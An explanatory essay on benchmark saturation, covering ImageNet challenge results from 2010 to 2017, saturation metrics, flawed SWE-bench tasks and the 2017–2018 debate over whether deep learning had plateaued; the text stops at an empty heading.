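# When saturated benchmarks made AI progress look stalled, from ImageNet to today

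## What benchmark saturation is and how it can look like a slowdown

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The items may be photographs to classify, passages of text with questions about them, or software bugs to repair, and the score is usually the share of items a system gets right. Because every system is tested on the same items under the same rule, plotting the best score to date for each year gives a rough picture of the field's progress.

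A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. The line on a chart of scores then flattens, much as it would if the technology had stopped improving. The question of whether the benchmark had saturated or progress had stalled has come up with ImageNet (photographs), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GLUE and SuperGLUE (general language understanding) and MMLU (exam questions), and observers at the time did not always agree on the answer.

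ImageNet scores show why saturation can be hard to distinguish from a slowdown. In the early 2010s, the record score rose by several percentage points in a good year. In 2021 the best system classified 91% of the images correctly, and in 2022 the record rose by only 0.1 points, as Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reported from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Either image classifiers had almost stopped improving, or they were still improving in ways that ImageNet could barely measure. Vanessa Parli, a member of the index's steering committee, thought no further improvement was possible on the benchmark. She may well be right, but the scores alone can't establish that without knowing how many of the remaining 9% of images a better classifier could have got right.

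### Ceiling, headroom and human baseline

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system can actually reach on it. The ceiling is nominally 100%, but in practice it is lower because some of the reference answers are wrong or ambiguous. When a reference answer is wrong (a label error), a system that answers correctly loses the mark. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes scores 97%. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the ceiling, so a record of 95% on this benchmark leaves two points of headroom rather than five.

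Finding the ceiling takes an expert check of the items, and hardly any benchmark comes with one, as *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out. Researchers often fall back on a human baseline, the score of a particular group of people, tested in a particular way, on the same items. Hurried crowdworkers and specialists with a library will set very different baselines on the same questions, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the test, how they qualified, how the developers recruited them and what resources they had.

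Systems can keep improving, and keep differing from one another, well after the best of them has passed the human baseline. On a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, Stanford HAI put the human baseline at about 80% and the best system at 84.3%.

Developers of most recent systems first train a model on a very large body of general data (pretraining), then adapt it to a task with a smaller labelled set (fine-tuning). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its general background knowledge. Better pretraining can therefore raise scores on many benchmarks at once. It can also make those scores misleading, because the general data may contain test items or their answers, which lets the model score well from memory.

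### Why a record curve goes flat

Ott and colleagues, who charted the record scores on thousands of vision and language benchmarks, distinguish three reasons a record may stand for a long time, all of which produce the same flat line on a chart. The technology may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, or the record may already be as high as any system can score.

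A benchmark record can stall because developers lose interest in the test, which is easy to overlook. The record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, could stop rising just because nobody submits new results. Several leading models score above 90% on it, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The same paper warns that a missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or because the result would make the model look bad.

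Whether progress looks stalled also depends on the period examined. In 2022, Ott and colleagues used ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, and a few months later Stanford HAI used it as an example of saturation. Both descriptions are consistent, because Ott and colleagues were looking at a decade of records and Stanford HAI at the most recent gain.

Telling whether the technology has stalled or the test has hit its ceiling requires evidence beyond the score curve. Scores on a harder test of the same skill should also be flat if the technology has stalled, but still rising if the old test has hit its ceiling. In the second case, checking the remaining errors on the old test should also reveal many faulty test items.

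OpenAI inspected SWE-bench Verified in this way. The benchmark is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model passes a problem if its code change satisfies a set of automatic tests. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected working solutions over a detail the problem description never mentioned.

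That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and a record of 80.9% would leave room for about three more points, rather than the nineteen the chart seems to show. The estimate is rough because models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes.

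On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, the record rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is hard to reconcile with a stall in coding ability. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the company's earlier advice to use it. With that many broken tasks, a model could reach 80.3% only by passing some of them, and one fault OpenAI found was tests so lax that they accepted incomplete fixes. Faulty tasks can therefore inflate a score as well as cap it, but they cannot explain the whole rise. Human reviewers counted more broken tasks, 34.1%, but even by that count at least 23 of the 57 points gained must have come from sound ones.

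### Saturation, stagnation and an index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is in stagnation: the best scores have stopped rising, or cannot be told apart, well below the ceiling. Stagnation can come from a real limit of current models, but also from a noisy or insensitive test, and it can end abruptly when a new kind of model arrives. The claim that AI has hit a wall is a claim of stagnation, and evidence of saturation does not support it.

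Akhtar and colleagues also offer a number, the saturation index, which they compute from the scores of the first and the fifth model on a benchmark's leaderboard. A score s, written as a fraction, has a standard error (the amount by which luck in the choice of items would typically move it) of roughly

√( s(1 − s) / m )

where m is an effective number of items. They set m to the square root of the true number, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the index is

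S = exp(−R²)

It runs from near 0, when the leaders are clearly separated, to 1, when they are tied. Values from 0.7 up to 0.9 count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose the first model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a benchmark of 10,000 items, which has an effective size of 100. The squared standard errors are 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.00090 and 0.88 × 0.12 / 100 = 0.00106, and the square root of their sum is about 0.044. Dividing the gap of 0.02 by this gives an R of about 0.45 and therefore an S of about 0.82, which counts as high saturation.

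The result depends heavily on the choice of effective size. If all 10,000 items are counted at full weight, the same two scores give an R of about 4.5 and an S of nearly zero, and the two models would be clearly different by ordinary statistical standards. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore much better for comparing benchmarks than for judging whether any single one is saturated.

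The formula also has no term for the benchmark's ceiling, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether progress has stopped. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in its place. If the two models scored 50% and 48% instead of 90% and 88%, S would rise to 0.92, because chance variation is largest in the middle of the scale. The index would be higher even though half the benchmark's range may remain. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high S at a low score reflects stagnation and not a solved task, but the reader has to check the score separately to tell which it is.

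Other researchers have used the index. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to seven writing benchmarks. But no definition of saturation is generally accepted. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80% accuracy, which had happened on 27 of its 52 benchmarks. This rule is simple to apply, but it ignores the gaps between models' scores. If the top model scores 92% on a 10,000-item benchmark and the fifth-ranked model scores 81%, the benchmark is saturated by the 80% rule, but its saturation index is below 0.01.

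### Three units for a gain

Whether progress has slowed also depends on the unit used to measure it. The usual unit is the percentage point, the difference between two scores. Relative error reduction is the fraction of the remaining errors that a new system removes. A gain in log-odds is the change in the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose the record on a benchmark rises from 60% to 70% in one year and, a few years later, from 96% to 98%.

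| Unit | From 60% to 70% | From 96% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 2 |
| Relative error reduction | 25% | 50% |
| Log-odds (natural logarithm) | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Suppose the top score on a benchmark rises from 60% to 70% in one year and from 96% to 98% in a later year. The later gain is a fifth as large in points, but the relative reduction in errors is twice as large (50% instead of 25%), and the gain in log-odds is more than 50% larger. These last two measures account for how few points remain near 100%, but they are sensitive to the highest achievable score. If 1.5% of the labels are wrong, avoidable errors fell from 2.5% to 0.5% in the later year, a reduction of 80% rather than 50%.

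Gains in a benchmark score should shrink as it nears the maximum, even when the technology improves at a steady pace. Ho and colleagues model a system's score as an S-shaped function of the difference between the system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. All systems score near zero on a benchmark that is far too hard and near the maximum on one that is far too easy, so more capability adds many points only in between. In the simplest version of their model, a system that starts at 50% and gains one unit of capability a year will score about 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in the following years. The yearly gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points look like a slowdown, but capability and the log-odds of the score both rise by exactly one unit each year.

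Log-odds do not measure capability itself. The even steps come from the curve that Ho and colleagues chose, and Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that other curves fit benchmark data about as well and would space the same models differently. The mix of tasks also matters. Lizka (2026) points out in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that if a benchmark happens to contain many tasks of similar difficulty, a small improvement in skill around that difficulty raises the score a lot, while a large improvement elsewhere barely changes it. These objections mostly don't affect how the systems rank, but they weaken any argument for a slowdown or an acceleration in AI progress that is based on the shape of a single curve.

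Changing the unit also doesn't always make a flat stretch disappear. ImageNet's record rose by 0.1 points in 2022, which removed about 1% of the remaining errors and added 0.01 in log-odds. That is a very small gain on any scale that takes 100% as the ceiling. Classifiers had little left to gain on ImageNet if the highest achievable accuracy was close to 91%, but they could have improved much more that year if it was several points higher.

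## ImageNet classification from 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet record of 91%, which barely moved in 2022, counts only a system's first guess about each photograph. Until 2017 researchers mostly used an easier score that allowed five guesses, and by then the best system was wrong on only 2.3% of the images. The yearly results up to 2017 also cover tasks harder than classification, which helps in judging whether scores levelled off because of the benchmark or the technology.

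ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted into about 22,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, its creators ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, on part of the collection.

### How the challenge worked

The classification task used 1,000 categories, including strawberries, water bottles and 120 breeds of dog. Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then ran them on a separate test set of 100,000 (150,000 in 2010). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues), the organisers' account of the first five years, explains that participants received the test images without labels, sent in their predictions and learned the results after the contest had closed. Teams therefore could not train on the answers or keep adjusting their systems until the test score looked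 good.

The organisers replaced some classes in 2011 and again in 2012, when they added 90 classes of dog. After that, the classification data stayed the same until the contest ended, according to its rules (ImageNet, 2017). Scores from 2012 onwards therefore use the same photographs and are only roughly comparable with those from 2010 and 2011.

The five guesses were a way round a labelling problem. Marking every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each image has a single label even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph that contains a strawberry and an apple but has only the label "strawberry". A system that answers "apple" has recognised something that is really there, and it has no way of knowing which of the two the organisers had in mind. They therefore accepted up to five answers and counted the image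 as correct if any of them matched the label. The top-5 error is

error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

where N is the number of test images, Cᵢ is the label of image i, cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the system's five answers, and d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise.

The organisers at first also computed top-1 error and a third measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures produced the same ranking, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. This choice matters for saturation because a system that can't distinguish two similar breeds can list both, so its top-5 score approaches the ceiling well before its top-1 score does.

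### The winning errors and what lowered them

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), presented at the closing workshop in July 2017, lists the winning top-5 error rates for each year from 2010 to 2017 as 28, 26, 16, 12, 7, 3.6, 3.0 and 2.3%.

The drop to 16% in 2012 came from AlexNet, a convolutional neural network from the University of Toronto. It learned its visual features from the training images, whereas earlier entries relied on features that researchers had designed by hand. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, no better than the 2011 winner. Within two years almost every team was using convolutional networks. In 2015 the winners introduced residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers. These shortcuts made it practical to train a network with 152 layers. The 2017 winners used squeeze-and-excitation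 networks, which learn to strengthen or weaken each internal feature depending on the whole image.

In January 2015, when the record error rate was 6.7%, Russakovsky and colleagues called the dataset "far from saturated". Even when they combined the best result for each class from any entry between 2012 and 2014, the error rate was 5.4%. This composite system was perfect on 121 classes but only 59% accurate on the hardest. It was least accurate on metal and transparent objects such as hooks and water bottles. Their judgement held up well, since the next winner cut the record error rate almost in half.

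### A human baseline from two people

Russakovsky and colleagues also measured how well people do on the task. They built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class, and had an annotator pick five classes. Untrained people do badly at this, mainly because they don't know that the right class is on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who had practised. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. In nearly half of those errors, the second annotator hadn't noticed that the correct class was an option.

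The 5.1% error often quoted as human performance is the score of one well-practised person. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images, 1.7 points worse than the person. A year later, residual networks reached 3.6%. The human score would typically vary by about 0.6 points depending on which 1,500 images were chosen, so the 2015 system was clearly ahead of this annotator. The record error fell again in the 2016 and 2017 contests.

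Other people might have an error rate below 5.1%. The two annotators both labeled the same 204 images, and they were both wrong on only 2.4% of them, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. This suggests that two people working together could have matched even the 2017 winner, but 2.4% of 204 is five images, which is far too few to be sure.

The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. Of the annotator's errors, 37% came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% from not knowing that a class existed. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds. It often missed small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's errors, and it did poorly on photographs altered with a colour filter. Much of the human error rate therefore reflects how well the annotator had learned the class list, and beating it is little evidence that a system can recognise ordinary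 objects in difficult photographs.

### The slowdown in three units

The table below gives each year's gain in the three units from the previous section, calculated from the rounded errors that Park and colleagues reported. The last column recalculates the relative error reduction assuming that 1.5 points of error were irreducible. The 1.5 is a hypothetical value, chosen for illustration.

| Year | Winning error | Gain in points | Relative error reduction | Gain in log-odds | Relative reduction if 1.5 points are irreducible |
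|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% | – | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 26% | 2 | 7% | 0.10 | 8% |
| 2012 | 16% | 10 | 38% | 0.61 | 41% |
| 2013 | 12% | 4 | 25% | 0.33 | 28% |
| 2014 | 7% | 5 | 42% | 0.59 | 48% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.4 | 49% | 0.70 | 62% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 17% | 0.19 | 29% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 23% | 0.27 | 47% |

Progress slowed after 2015, but most of the apparent drop comes from measuring in percentage points when few points were left to gain. Winners gained an average of 4.9 points a year up to 2015 and 0.65 a year afterwards, less than a seventh as much. In log-odds, the average gain fell by about half, from 0.47 to 0.23 a year. The relative error reduction also fell, from 49% in 2015 to 17% in 2016 and 23% in 2017.

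Rounding slightly exaggerates the 2015 improvement, because the 2014 error was 6.66%, not 7%. With unrounded scores, the error fell by 3.1 percentage points in 2015, a relative reduction of 46%. ImageNet lists winning errors of 2.991% for 2016 and 2.251% for 2017, which are relative reductions of 16% and 25%. The pattern is the same as with the rounded figures. The 2017 gain amounts to 740 fewer mistakes on 100,000 test images, about ten times what chance would typically produce.

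The final contest also came early, with a deadline of 30 June 2017, less than ten months after the main 2016 deadline of 9 September (ImageNet, 2016). At the same pace over a full year, the error would have fallen by about 28% rather than 23%, slightly more than in 2013. That leaves 2016 as the only clearly slow year after AlexNet. Shortly before the 2017 scores came out, the software company ScienceSoft (2017) took the 2016 result as a possible sign that progress in image classification was slowing.

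A single slow year is weak evidence about the next one. In 2011 the error fell by only 7%, the smallest relative reduction in the series, but in 2012 AlexNet lowered it by ten percentage points. The change of classes makes the two years harder to compare, but it is not enough to explain a drop that large.

The ceiling explains more of the remaining slowdown if fewer of the last errors were avoidable. If 1.5 percentage points of error were unavoidable, the 2017 winner removed 47% of the avoidable errors, about the same share as the 2014 winner, and there was hardly any slowdown left by the end. But when Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found wrong labels on only five, or 0.3%. If only 0.3 points were unavoidable, the winners in the last three years removed 51%, 18% and 26% of the avoidable errors, and the slowdown is almost as large as before.

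Besides wrong labels, ambiguous photographs may also cause irreducible error, because some contain more than five of the 1,000 classes and give little hint of which one the label refers to. Images with several objects accounted for 12 of the first annotator's errors and 24 of GoogLeNet's. Adding the five wrong labels gives about 1.1% of the images for the person and 1.9% for the system, so 1.5 points of irreducible error is a plausible assumption. It may still be too high, since a system can avoid these errors by learning which object labellers tended to name in a crowded picture.

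The spread among the leading teams is no better a guide. In 2016 the top five teams' best entries were within 0.27 points of one another. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, described in the previous section, is about 0.96 for those scores, which counts as very high saturation. The 2017 winner made a quarter fewer errors than the 2016 winner, the gap between first and fifth grew to 0.95 points, and the index fell to about 0.58, below the threshold for high saturation. The teams had reached similar scores in 2016, but at least one of them could still do considerably better.

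### Harder tasks in the same contest

If the test's ceiling were the only thing slowing progress in classification, progress should have kept its earlier pace on the several tasks in the same contests that still had plenty of room for improvement. In single-object localisation, a system had to name the labelled object and draw a box around it, again with five attempts. In object detection, it had to find every object from 200 classes, and it lost marks for missed objects, false alarms and duplicate boxes. A box normally counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together.

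The detection score, mean average precision, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A system that reports only its surest detections has high precision and low recall, and reporting more detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision is the mean of these averages over all classes, with 1 as a perfect score.

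According to Park and colleagues, the best detection score rose from 0.23 in 2013 to 0.44 in 2014, 0.62 in 2015, 0.66 in 2016 and 0.73 in 2017. A score of 0.66 left a lot of room for improvement, and the gain of 0.07 in 2017 was larger than the gain of 0.04 in 2016. The next table compares the tasks by the share of the remaining shortfall that each year's winner removed. The shortfall is the error rate for classification and localisation, and 1 minus the score for detection.

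| Task | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 49% | 17% | 23% |
| Single-object localisation | 64% | 14% | 19% |
| Object detection | 32% | 11% | 21% |

Progress on all three tasks was very good in 2015, weak in 2016, and then partly recovered. Scores nearing the maximum cannot explain this pattern in detection, where the 2016 winner was still 0.34 short of a perfect score. Progress in object recognition probably did slow after 2015, at least compared with that exceptional year, when residual networks arrived. But it continued, and detection still gained seven points in less than ten months.

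The 2016 and 2017 detection scores are not quite comparable, because the organisers added 5,500 new images to the test set in 2017. The whole gain also came from a single team, which scored 0.732. The runner-up scored 0.658, slightly below 2016's winning score of 0.663. In classification, by contrast, four teams beat the previous year's record.

Results for video were more mixed. Systems had to detect objects from 30 classes in short clips, and the organisers scored them in two ways. The best frame-by-frame score rose from 0.68 in 2015 to 0.81 in 2016, but only to 0.82 in 2017. The other score also required tracking, such as recognising that a dog in one frame was the same dog in the next. Park and colleagues reported that the best tracking score rose from 0.545 in 2016 to 0.641 in 2017. The frame-by-frame score therefore made video detection look stalled in a year when tracking improved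 by almost ten points.

The gain in tracking may have been smaller. ImageNet's own results for 2016 list the winner's score as 0.559 instead of 0.545, which would reduce the gain to about eight points. Among entries that used extra training data, the best score rose by six points, from 0.584 to 0.643. The organisers had also renewed part of the video test set. By any of these figures, tracking improved much more than frame-by-frame detection.

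### The end of the challenge

The workshop announcement from ImageNet (2017) described that year's competition as the last and proposed to discuss unanswered questions and future directions, from robot vision to the use of computer vision in industry. In *Where have we been?*, the workshop's first talk, Li and Deng credited the eight contests with a tenfold reduction in classification error and a threefold improvement in detection. They then handed the three remaining tasks to Kaggle, a data science competition website with more than a million members, because, they said, democratising AI requires democratising data.

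Li and Deng planned research that went beyond naming objects. One of their examples was a photograph of a man weighing himself while someone behind him secretly presses a foot on the scale and others laugh. An object recogniser can label the people and the scale, but understanding the joke takes some knowledge of what the man wants, how the extra foot changes the reading and what the prankster intends. As a next step, they pointed to Visual Genome, a dataset of about 108,000 images with descriptions, questions and answers, and records of how the objects relate.

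Observers gave saturation as the reason for stopping, though neither the announcement nor the slides of the talk did. Clark (2017), in *Import AI*, thought it was a good time to end because systems had exhausted much of what was interesting in the test. *New computer vision challenge wants to teach robots to see in 3D* (2017) reported that a 3D vision contest would take over now that computers were so good at categorising images. The organisers may well have agreed. Alex Berg, one of them, recalled in 2017 that the team had tried to retire one part of the challenge as early as 2014, but that companies including Google and Facebook had objected because they liked having a central benchmark.

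Entries fell from 172 in 2016 to 115 in 2017, the contest's final year. Each entry is one submission, and a team could make several. In 2017 the organisers also dropped two tasks on whole scenes, but this does not account for the fall, because both totals match the number of submissions that ImageNet lists for the other tasks alone.

Those lists also show that submissions fell from 55 to 42 for classification and localisation, which formed a single task, from 57 to 41 for detection, and from 60 to 32 for video. If teams had left mainly because the classification test was saturated, that task should have had the largest drop, but it had the smallest. The shorter interval between contests may have contributed to the decline, since it gave teams about two months less than usual to prepare something new.

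## Claims in 2017 and 2018 that deep learning had levelled off

The convolutional networks that came to dominate the ImageNet contest are an example of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. From September 2017, several prominent researchers and writers suggested that deep learning was running out of room to improve. Some pointed to small recent gains in fields such as image recognition. More often they pointed to things deep learning had never done well, such as learning from a handful of examples or driving a car without human supervision. Benchmark saturation can explain the small gains but not these failures.

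### Who claimed what

In September 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, who developed AlexNet with two of his students, told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and would "throw it all away and start again". Backpropagation is the method used to train nearly all deep learning systems. It works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. Hinton thought major progress would probably need entirely new methods. Other scientists at a conference Hinton attended told Axios that backpropagation still had a central role, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017).

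Hinton later rejected the usual reading of this remark. He told Ford (2018), in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence*, that he had been talking about the brain, which may not use backpropagation. He thought that if the brain uses another method, that method would be worth trying in artificial systems too, but that it "would be crazy" to stop using backpropagation. By then other critics had cited him as a founder of the field who had lost faith in it.

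Two weeks after the Axios report, James Somers wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) that if researchers had already got nearly all they could out of backpropagation, this "might mean a plateau for progress in artificial intelligence". He noted that Hinton's main paper on the method dated from 1986 and that recent progress owed more to engineering than to new science. The method's age is weak evidence of a plateau because, by Somers's own account, computers took 26 years to become fast enough to show what backpropagation could do.

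François Chollet, a Google researcher who wrote the neural network library Keras, made a more definite claim on 18 December 2017. He said that in 2016 and 2017 deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems where it had brought dramatic improvements, such as vision and speech. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, used the statement as an epigraph in *Deep Learning* (2018). He argued that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" on the way to artificial general intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems as flexibly as people do. He acknowledged considerable progress in image and speech recognition and wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many.

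Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, went further in *AI winter is well on its way* (28 May 2018). He predicted another AI "winter", a collapse of funding and interest like those that had ended earlier booms. The table sorts the five critics' arguments by the evidence behind them.

| Critic | Small gains | Weak transfer or robustness | Appetite for data | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
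| Hinton | – | – | Yes | – |
| Somers | – | Yes | Yes | In passing |
| Chollet | Yes, without figures | – | – | – |
| Marcus | Only by quoting Chollet | Yes | Yes | As a risk to funding |
| Piekniewski | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, his main evidence |

### The argument from ImageNet scores

The ImageNet results partly support Chollet, since even object detection, which was far from its ceiling, improved little in 2016. But progress in both detection and classification sped up again in 2017.

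Chollet had already seen that ImageNet could understate an improvement. *Xception* (Chollet, 2016) compared a new network design of that name with Google's Inception V3, which was about the same size. On ImageNet, Xception's first guess was right for 79.0% of the images, against 78.2% for Inception V3. On JFT, an internal Google collection of 350 million images in 17,000 categories, Xception's score was 4.3% higher in relative terms, which Chollet considered a much larger gain. He suspected that Inception V3 was overfitted to ImageNet because its developers had designed it with that test in mind. The contrast depends partly on the unit, though, since Xception also lowered the top-5 error on ImageNet from 5.9% to 5.5%, a relative reduction of about 7%.

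Piekniewski used Xception to argue that extra computing power had stopped helping. He took his evidence from a chart in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which shows how much computation went into training well-known systems. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deep learning has effectively solved ImageNet, though not vision as a whole.
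2. Two later families of image classifiers, VGG and residual networks, used about ten times as much compute as AlexNet. Xception used more again, but only slightly outperformed Inception on ImageNet.
3. Image classification architectures therefore saturated at about 100 times AlexNet's compute.
4. An AlexNet 1,000 times bigger would not give qualitatively better results.
5. More compute buys little without at least ten times as much training data, which in practice is available only in simulated games.

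The third step mistakenly uses scores on a test near its ceiling as evidence about the returns to compute. If ImageNet was already solved, even a far better classifier could have scored only slightly higher on it. Piekniewski offered no results from a harder image recognition test, which might have shown whether more compute still helped.

ImageNet was also further from solved than he assumed when he wrote that "essentially AlexNet solved ImageNet". By 2017, later systems had removed about 86% of AlexNet's top-5 errors. There was even more room for improvement when systems had one guess per image instead of five, as Xception got 21% of the images wrong.

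The next table lists OpenAI's compute estimates beside the error rates in Chollet's paper. OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The figure for Xception, Chollet's network, comes from applying OpenAI's method to its three days of training on ImageNet.

| Network | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of AlexNet's compute | Top-5 error | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
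| VGG-16 | 0.098 | about 17 | 9.9% | 28.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.117 | about 20 | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| Xception | about 0.5 | about 90 | 5.5% | 21.0% |

ResNet-152 used only slightly more compute than VGG-16 but made a third fewer top-5 errors, so most of that gain probably came from its design. Xception fits Piekniewski's view better. It used more than four times as much compute as ResNet-152, but made 18% fewer top-5 errors and only 9% fewer top-1 errors. These two networks also differ in design, though, so the figures don't isolate the effect of compute.

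Piekniewski relied on a comparison between Xception and Inception V3 that can't show the effect of compute. Chollet trained both networks on 60 graphics processors for about three days and gave them nearly the same number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns, so that any difference in the scores would come from the design.

Xception's position on OpenAI's chart is misleading too. OpenAI put its training compute at 5.0 petaflop/s-days, about 860 times AlexNet's, by assuming that 60 processors ran for 30 days. That matches Chollet's training run on JFT, not the one on ImageNet. The chart therefore seems to show a huge amount of compute producing a tiny gain on ImageNet, when most of that compute was used to train a network on a different dataset. Chollet stopped the JFT run after a month, though he estimated that full training would take more than three months.

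None of these networks is nearly large enough to test the claim about an AlexNet 1,000 times bigger. Such a network would have 60 billion parameters, while AlexNet has about 60 million and Xception has 23 million. Much larger vision models later improved on these scores.

Contrary to Piekniewski, OpenAI concluded that more compute seems to improve performance predictably in many fields. The chart doesn't establish this either, because it plots compute over time and doesn't show performance.

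Piekniewski's point about data is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how close ImageNet scores were to their ceiling. A bigger network may well need more examples before it can benefit from its size. But he was wrong that only simulated games could supply those examples. JFT had about 290 times as many images as the ImageNet training set, although only researchers at Google could use it.

### Weak transfer, brittleness and appetite for data

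Marcus listed ten problems with deep learning and traced many of them to a single weakness: networks do well only on cases that resemble their training data. For example, a system that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. Other networks mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, and reading comprehension systems lost much of their accuracy when researchers added a distracting sentence to the text.

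Marcus illustrated the weakness with his own experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to output whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. A person would see at once that the rule is to copy the input, but the networks got some new even numbers right and every odd number wrong, giving 14 for 15, for instance. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place.

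Somers gave a similar example from image captioning. A program correctly described a pile of doughnuts on a table, but it captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth "The boy is holding a baseball bat". He also wrote that a deep learning system might need 40 million pictures to recognise a hot dog, while a two-year-old needs to see only one.

Saturation does not weaken these arguments. A network can score close to the maximum on ImageNet and still fail on photographs unlike those it trained on, and the critics complained that high scores hid such failures.

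But most of the examples show what systems couldn't do at the time, not whether they were improving. Showing that progress has levelled off requires evidence that a weakness persisted, and Marcus had some. Researchers had found in 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could fool a network, and four years of work had produced no robust solution. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that newer language networks still failed when a task required them to combine familiar parts systematically, a problem Marcus had raised in 2001. These are claims of stagnation in particular abilities, and progress on others could continue.

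Hinton also worried about data. In a 2017 paper that Marcus quotes, he and two colleagues warned that convolutional networks have difficulty recognising objects from new viewpoints. Overcoming this requires either far more feature detectors or far more labelled pictures, and the number needed grows exponentially. Hinton's proposed alternative, capsules, had not yet brought a dramatic improvement when Somers interviewed him.

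According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied that Marcus might have confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. The distinction matters because a network can also learn from unlabelled data, which is much easier to collect. Marcus had discussed this possibility in his paper and thought it useful, but he expected the resulting systems to need just as much data and to be no better at open-ended reasoning.

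After readers attacked his post, Piekniewski (2018) put more weight on brittleness in *AI winter addendum*. He cited new research in which image classifiers lost accuracy when pictures were slightly rotated or shifted, or even when a single pixel was changed. He also cited a study in which researchers built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a widely used image benchmark, and made it as similar as possible to the old one. Accuracy dropped substantially across the classifiers tested. Piekniewski blamed years of reusing the same test images, which lets researchers gradually tune their systems to them. If he was right, ImageNet scores could have the same problem, and small differences between them would be an even worse guide to what compute can achieve.

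### Self-driving cars

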